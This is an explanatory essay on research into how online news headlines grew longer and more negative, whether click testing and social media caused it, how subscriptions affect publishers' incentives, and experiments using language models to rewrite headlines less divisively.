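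Headlines grew by about a quarter of a word a year, which would add up to five words over two decades. More of them contained a verb, a pronoun or a word such as "why" or "how", and more were negative. Traditional headlines without a main verb, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", became less common. They made up roughly half of those in *The New York Times* in 2000. On many of the measures, news headlines became less like the scientific titles and more like Upworthy's headlines.

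Headlines in quality newspapers changed about as much as those in popular ones. Nickl and colleagues used reliability ratings from the company Ad Fontes Media to compare a group that included *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* with one that included the *Daily Mail* and the *New York Post*. They left out the least reliable outlets, whose headlines may have changed more.

Political leaning made more of a difference, with negative headlines increasing most at right-leaning outlets. But in Rozado and colleagues' fixed set of 18 outlets, the trend was milder on the right, so this result may depend on which outlets a study includes.

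The Google News collection has a similar problem, because its mix of outlets changes from year to year. Across the whole collection, full-sentence headlines became more common until 2018 and then less common, but among the outlets it covered consistently, they kept becoming more common.

A headline can also become more like Upworthy's without becoming clickbait. The informative headline that won the *New York Times* test described earlier, "Thirteen of his family died from Ebola. He lived.", has two verbs and two pronouns. The Max Planck Society's summary of the research, *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*, describes headlines as increasingly focused on click-through rates. This overstates the findings, because Nickl and colleagues had no click data for the news outlets and did not measure editors' aims.

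### Did clicks cause the change?

Negativity in headlines grew faster after 2010, soon after Facebook introduced its "like" button and Twitter its retweet button, and at about the time publishers began testing headlines. Rozado and colleagues suggest that these changes may have contributed. A statistical test confirmed that the trend differed before and after 2010.

That test compares the periods before and after a year the researchers chose, so it doesn't show that 2010 fits better than another year, such as 2008, when the financial crisis gave newspapers plenty of bad news to report. Headlines had also been getting more negative since 2000, before any of these tools existed. Rozado and colleagues say that 20 yearly figures are too few to be sure of the break, and that they can only speculate about its cause.

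Fear and anger rose more in the news than sadness, but sadness was the only emotion that increased clicks at Upworthy. This counts against the simplest explanation, that editors learned from click-through rates which emotions to use. Social media could still be a cause, since anger may increase sharing more than clicking.

Similarly, longer headlines did not consistently win more clicks in publishers' tests. Nickl and colleagues cite a study in which journalists made headlines longer when rewriting them for an online audience, but this did not affect click-through rates. Writers can adopt an "online" style because they believe it works or their colleagues use it.

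Several other causes fit the trends. Websites have more room than printed pages for two-sentence headlines. Writing in general may have become more informal. There may also have been more bad news, or newspapers may have devoted more of their coverage to it. *Monitoring Canada's Health Care Polycrisis Through News Headline Analysis* found that the tone of Canadian health headlines from 2020 to 2025 dipped during crises, as one would expect whether or not editors were watching clicks.

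Nickl and colleagues looked at each section of *The New York Times* separately to check whether changing subjects could explain their results. They found the same general trends across sections, so a shift from sport to politics, for example, can't fully explain them. But subjects can also change within a section, as when the world pages cover more wars. Shim, Kreutner and Strohmaier assembled more than six million headlines from five American outlets for *Long-Term Topic Dynamics in U.S. News Coverage*. This collection could help separate changes in subject from changes in style.

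The year of publication is a proxy for all these causes, so analyzing the trend alone can't separate them. A better approach would be to compare publishers that started testing headlines with publishers that didn't. Suppose 30% of headlines were negative in both groups at first, and the share rose to 38% among publishers that tested and 35% among the others. Events and fashions that affected both groups could account for five percentage points of the rise, leaving three that might be due to testing. But the publishers that chose to test might already have been the most eager for clicks, which could also explain the difference.

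### Reputation when readers arrive one story at a time

Munger's *All the News That's Fit to Click* gives an economic reason to expect headlines to get worse. Someone who buys the same newspaper every day can punish it for a misleading headline by switching to another, but people scrolling through a feed choose one story at a time, often because a friend shared it, and may hardly notice who published it. Starting a website is also cheap, so a newcomer with no reputation to lose can make money from a burst of traffic. Economists call a market this easy to enter *contestable*.

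A simple inequality shows how this changes a publisher's incentives. A misleading headline is profitable if:

e × a > n × m × L

On the left, e is the number of extra clicks and a is the advertising revenue from each. On the right, n is the number of readers who feel misled, m is the share of them who remember which publisher misled them, and L is the future revenue the publisher loses from each reader who remembers.

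Suppose a misleading headline brings a publisher 1,000 extra clicks worth 2 cents each, or $20, but disappoints 3,000 readers. Each of those readers who remembers the publisher makes one fewer visit later, also worth 2 cents. If 80% remember, the publisher loses $48 in later visits and would have earned more with an honest headline. If the readers came through a feed and only 20% remember, it loses $12 in later visits and still comes out $8 ahead.

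Many people share news links without opening them, so they can spread a misleading headline without discovering that it misled them or feeling let down by the article. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 35 million Facebook posts, which found that people had forwarded about 75% of news links without clicking on them first.

The similar trends at quality and popular newspapers give Munger's argument some support, because the newspapers with the best reputations should have changed least if reputation still restrained publishers. That support is limited because Nickl and colleagues mostly counted things like pronouns and verbs, which newspapers can use without harming their reputations. Testing the argument would require measuring how often headlines misrepresented their articles.

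### Do subscriptions reward restraint?

The usual reply to Munger is that a publisher with subscribers has more to lose. If just one of the 3,000 disappointed readers would otherwise have bought a $35 monthly subscription, the publisher loses more in the first month than the $20 it gained from advertising.

Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, provide the best evidence for this reply. They followed every registered user of a leading European newspaper for 40 weeks in the late 2010s. They used a language model and a second classifier trained on parliamentary speeches to measure how polarising each article was, including whether it took a political side or used hostile "us versus them" language.

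People who read polarising articles may differ from people who don't, so Yan and Miller could not simply compare the two. They used the fact that the paper's output varied from week to week and affected readers differently depending on their interests. The exposure of reader i in week t is:

exposure = Σₖ (reader i's usual share of reading on topic k) × (polarising content on topic k in week t)

If the paper publishes ten more polarising politics articles than usual one week and its arts coverage doesn't change, exposure rises by eight points for a reader whose reading is 80% politics and by two points for one whose reading is 20% politics. If the first reader's behaviour then changes more, the articles are a likely reason. The method works only if editors weren't responding to what those readers already wanted. That assumption is plausible here because the paper planned its coverage at weekly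 conferences and did not use automated headline testing.

More polarising content kept people on the site longer but did not increase subscriptions. Yan and Miller also made a comparison using a national election, which raised interest in politics among readers at home but not among the paper's readers in a neighbouring country with the same language. During the election period, polarising content reduced new subscriptions and led more subscribers to cancel.

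The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Yan and Miller estimate that one more click on an emotionally polarising article during the election lowered a reader's weekly chance of subscribing by about 1.6 percentage points. The average weekly chance was only 0.63%, so a typical reader's chance could not have fallen that much. They also calculate that the lost subscription revenue was at least 59 times the advertising revenue from the click. That figure is also uncertain, but even if the true ratio were a tenth of that, this newspaper would lose more from polarising articles in subscriptions than it gained in advertising.

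The evidence comes from a single newspaper known for covering both sides, and its readers presumably value that. A partisan publisher might gain subscribers from the same articles. Yan and Miller also studied whole articles, so their results show how political hostility affects subscriptions but don't measure the effect of a curiosity gap. And the reply doesn't apply to a website that sells only advertising.

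### What experiments on readers have found

Munger and colleagues' *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* reports two experiments that randomly assigned people to read either clickbait or traditional headlines. The researchers recruited one sample through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and another through Facebook advertisements aimed at people likely to enjoy clickbait. The clickbait headlines had no clear effect on hostility between parties, trust in the media or how much people remembered.

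Molyneux and Coddington (2020) found that a clickbait headline can lower an article's perceived credibility and quality. The two results are compatible, because a reader can think less of one article without losing trust in the media as a whole.

The finding on learning is only partly reassuring. Feroz and Kunst cite an earlier experiment in which headlines affected what people remembered and inferred even when they had read the whole article. People who see only the headline learn little if it withholds the main fact, and may come away believing something false if it exaggerates.

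A single-session experiment works well for studying immediate reactions, such as whether a headline makes an article seem less credible or gives a wrong idea of what happened, but poorly for studying trust, which people build up or lose over years. Someone who sees 50 headlines a day sees more than 18,000 in a year, so ten more in an experiment add very little to that total. The people in the control group have also seen years of clickbait. An experiment can therefore find no effect from a few more headlines even if all the earlier ones had a large cumulative effect.

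Experiments can also err in the other direction, because participants pay attention to headlines they would normally scroll past, and an effect measured a minute later may be gone by the next day. The experiments on people's own feeds lasted much longer, but they changed many kinds of post at once, so they can't isolate the effect of headlines. To find out whether clickbait wears down trust, a publisher could show one random group of regular readers only plain headlines for a year and another group its usual ones, then compare how much each group trusts it and how many in each have cancelled.

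### Less divisive headlines written by AI

Two research teams have used AI to make headlines less divisive. In *Disse nyhetene klikker vi lettest på* ("These are the news stories we click on most readily"), Trattner (2026) describes how his team at the University of Bergen in Norway first analysed the headlines of more than 20,000 articles from the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*. They found that headlines about politics, society and war were more often negative and confrontational than those about lifestyle and entertainment.

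Trattner concludes that news seems polarising partly because of the tone editors choose, not just because of readers' existing views. The comparison between subjects can't establish this, since war is grimmer than lifestyle whatever words an editor uses. Rewriting the headline for a single story is a better test. When AI did this, people found the headlines less polarising, and their interest did not fall.

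Feroz and Kunst took 20 headlines of opinion pieces from MSNBC, a left-leaning American broadcaster, and chose the ten that conservatives trusted least. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite each headline and the line of text below it in two ways. One method only replaced emotional words with milder ones, while the other could restructure the sentence to suit a conservative style.

| Version | Headline |
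|---|---|
| Original | "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" |
| Milder words | "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate" |
| Reframed | "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination" |

In the first study, 176 Republicans each rated ten headlines, some original and some with milder words. The second study used the reframed headlines and included 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. Feroz and Kunst also had o3-mini simulate each participant, matching their age, sex, race and attitudes. The table shows how much the rewriting changed conservatives' ratings on seven-point scales.

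| Rating | Milder words, people | Milder words, simulated | Reframed, people | Reframed, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Open to considering the view | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |

Milder words had no detectable effect on real conservatives' trust in the headlines. Reframing the headlines raised their trust, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Liberals also trusted the reframed headlines slightly more than the originals.

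The simulated readers responded to both kinds of rewriting, and more strongly than people did. Five other OpenAI models also showed effects from the milder words that people did not, which suggests that o3-mini's preference for its own writing does not alone explain the result. Three of the six models wrongly predicted that reframing would put liberals off. The models also predicted the biggest effect among people who identified most strongly with their political side, but among real readers it was biggest for those who trusted the media least.

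A newsroom that asked a model to check its rewrites would therefore have approved the milder words, even though they had no effect on readers. Asking people to compare drafts could also have misled it. When Feroz and Kunst showed another 100 conservatives both versions side by side, the participants rated the milder one as less biased, by 3.7 points out of 100. But people in the main study saw only one version of each headline, as readers of a news site do, and they did not notice a difference.

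### Less divisive or less accurate?

The reframed headline about the Civil Rights Act is calmer partly because it says something different. The original makes an accusation, as an opinion piece's headline may. The new one reports that someone unnamed views Trump's stance that way. The text below the original headline says an order would make it easier for businesses to discriminate when hiring. In the new version, the White House "intends to simplify hiring regulations", a purpose the original never mentioned.

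Feroz and Kunst had told the model not to add or remove facts. But when 88 conservatives compared the originals with the reframed versions, they said a factual claim had changed in 38% of their judgements, compared with 24% for the milder words. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from changing the claim rather than stating it more calmly.

The researchers tried to rule this out by adjusting for people's ratings of how similar each pair was in meaning, and their results barely changed. But both headlines in a pair share one rating, so adjusting for it could hardly affect the difference between them. It would be more informative to check whether reframing worked equally well for pairs that people rated as nearly identical in meaning.

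A calm headline, like a sensational one, can mislead readers. Someone who clicks the reframed version expecting a report on a disputed policy will instead find a column attacking it. An editor would need to check such a rewrite against the article as carefully as a headline written to win clicks.

The design of *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these questions. The study independently varied how extreme the tone of an AI-rewritten article was and whether the article was balanced or one-sided. But with about 180 Americans in the four main groups, such a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the gain in trust that Feroz and Kunst found.

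### Would readers still click?

Trattner's result would matter most to publishers if readers were as likely to click on the calmer headlines. Feroz and Kunst did not measure clicks either. They asked whether people would be open to the view in the article, and someone can be open to a view without wanting to read about it.

There is good reason to doubt that stated interest would carry over fully to clicks. Facebook users clicked on vague headlines despite preferring informative ones, and simple headlines did far better with paid participants than on live sites. Jung and An cite a study of 183 changes at Upworthy, where effects estimated without live readers were only weakly related to the real effects.

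AI models also tend to make news more polarising when they make it more engaging. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), researchers found this pattern when they asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite news articles, and polarisation fell when they asked for less engaging versions. They then trained a model to raise engagement while limiting polarisation. The results are based on scores for whole articles, not on clicks.

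The loss of clicks might still be small: removing a negative word might reduce clicks by only about as much as adding one increased them at Upworthy. No survey of ordinary size could detect such a loss, so a finding that interest did not fall does not rule it out. A live experiment would need around two million impressions of each version, which a large publisher could reach by pooling about 640 tests of the size typical at Upworthy.

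Even if two headlines had equal click-through rates, a feed that rewards comments could send more traffic to the more divisive one. On a publisher's own site, however, the less divisive headline could lose a few clicks and still make more money, if Yan and Miller's results apply to headlines. So a newspaper that ran the experiment would need to track subscriptions and cancellations for several months after the clicks came in.
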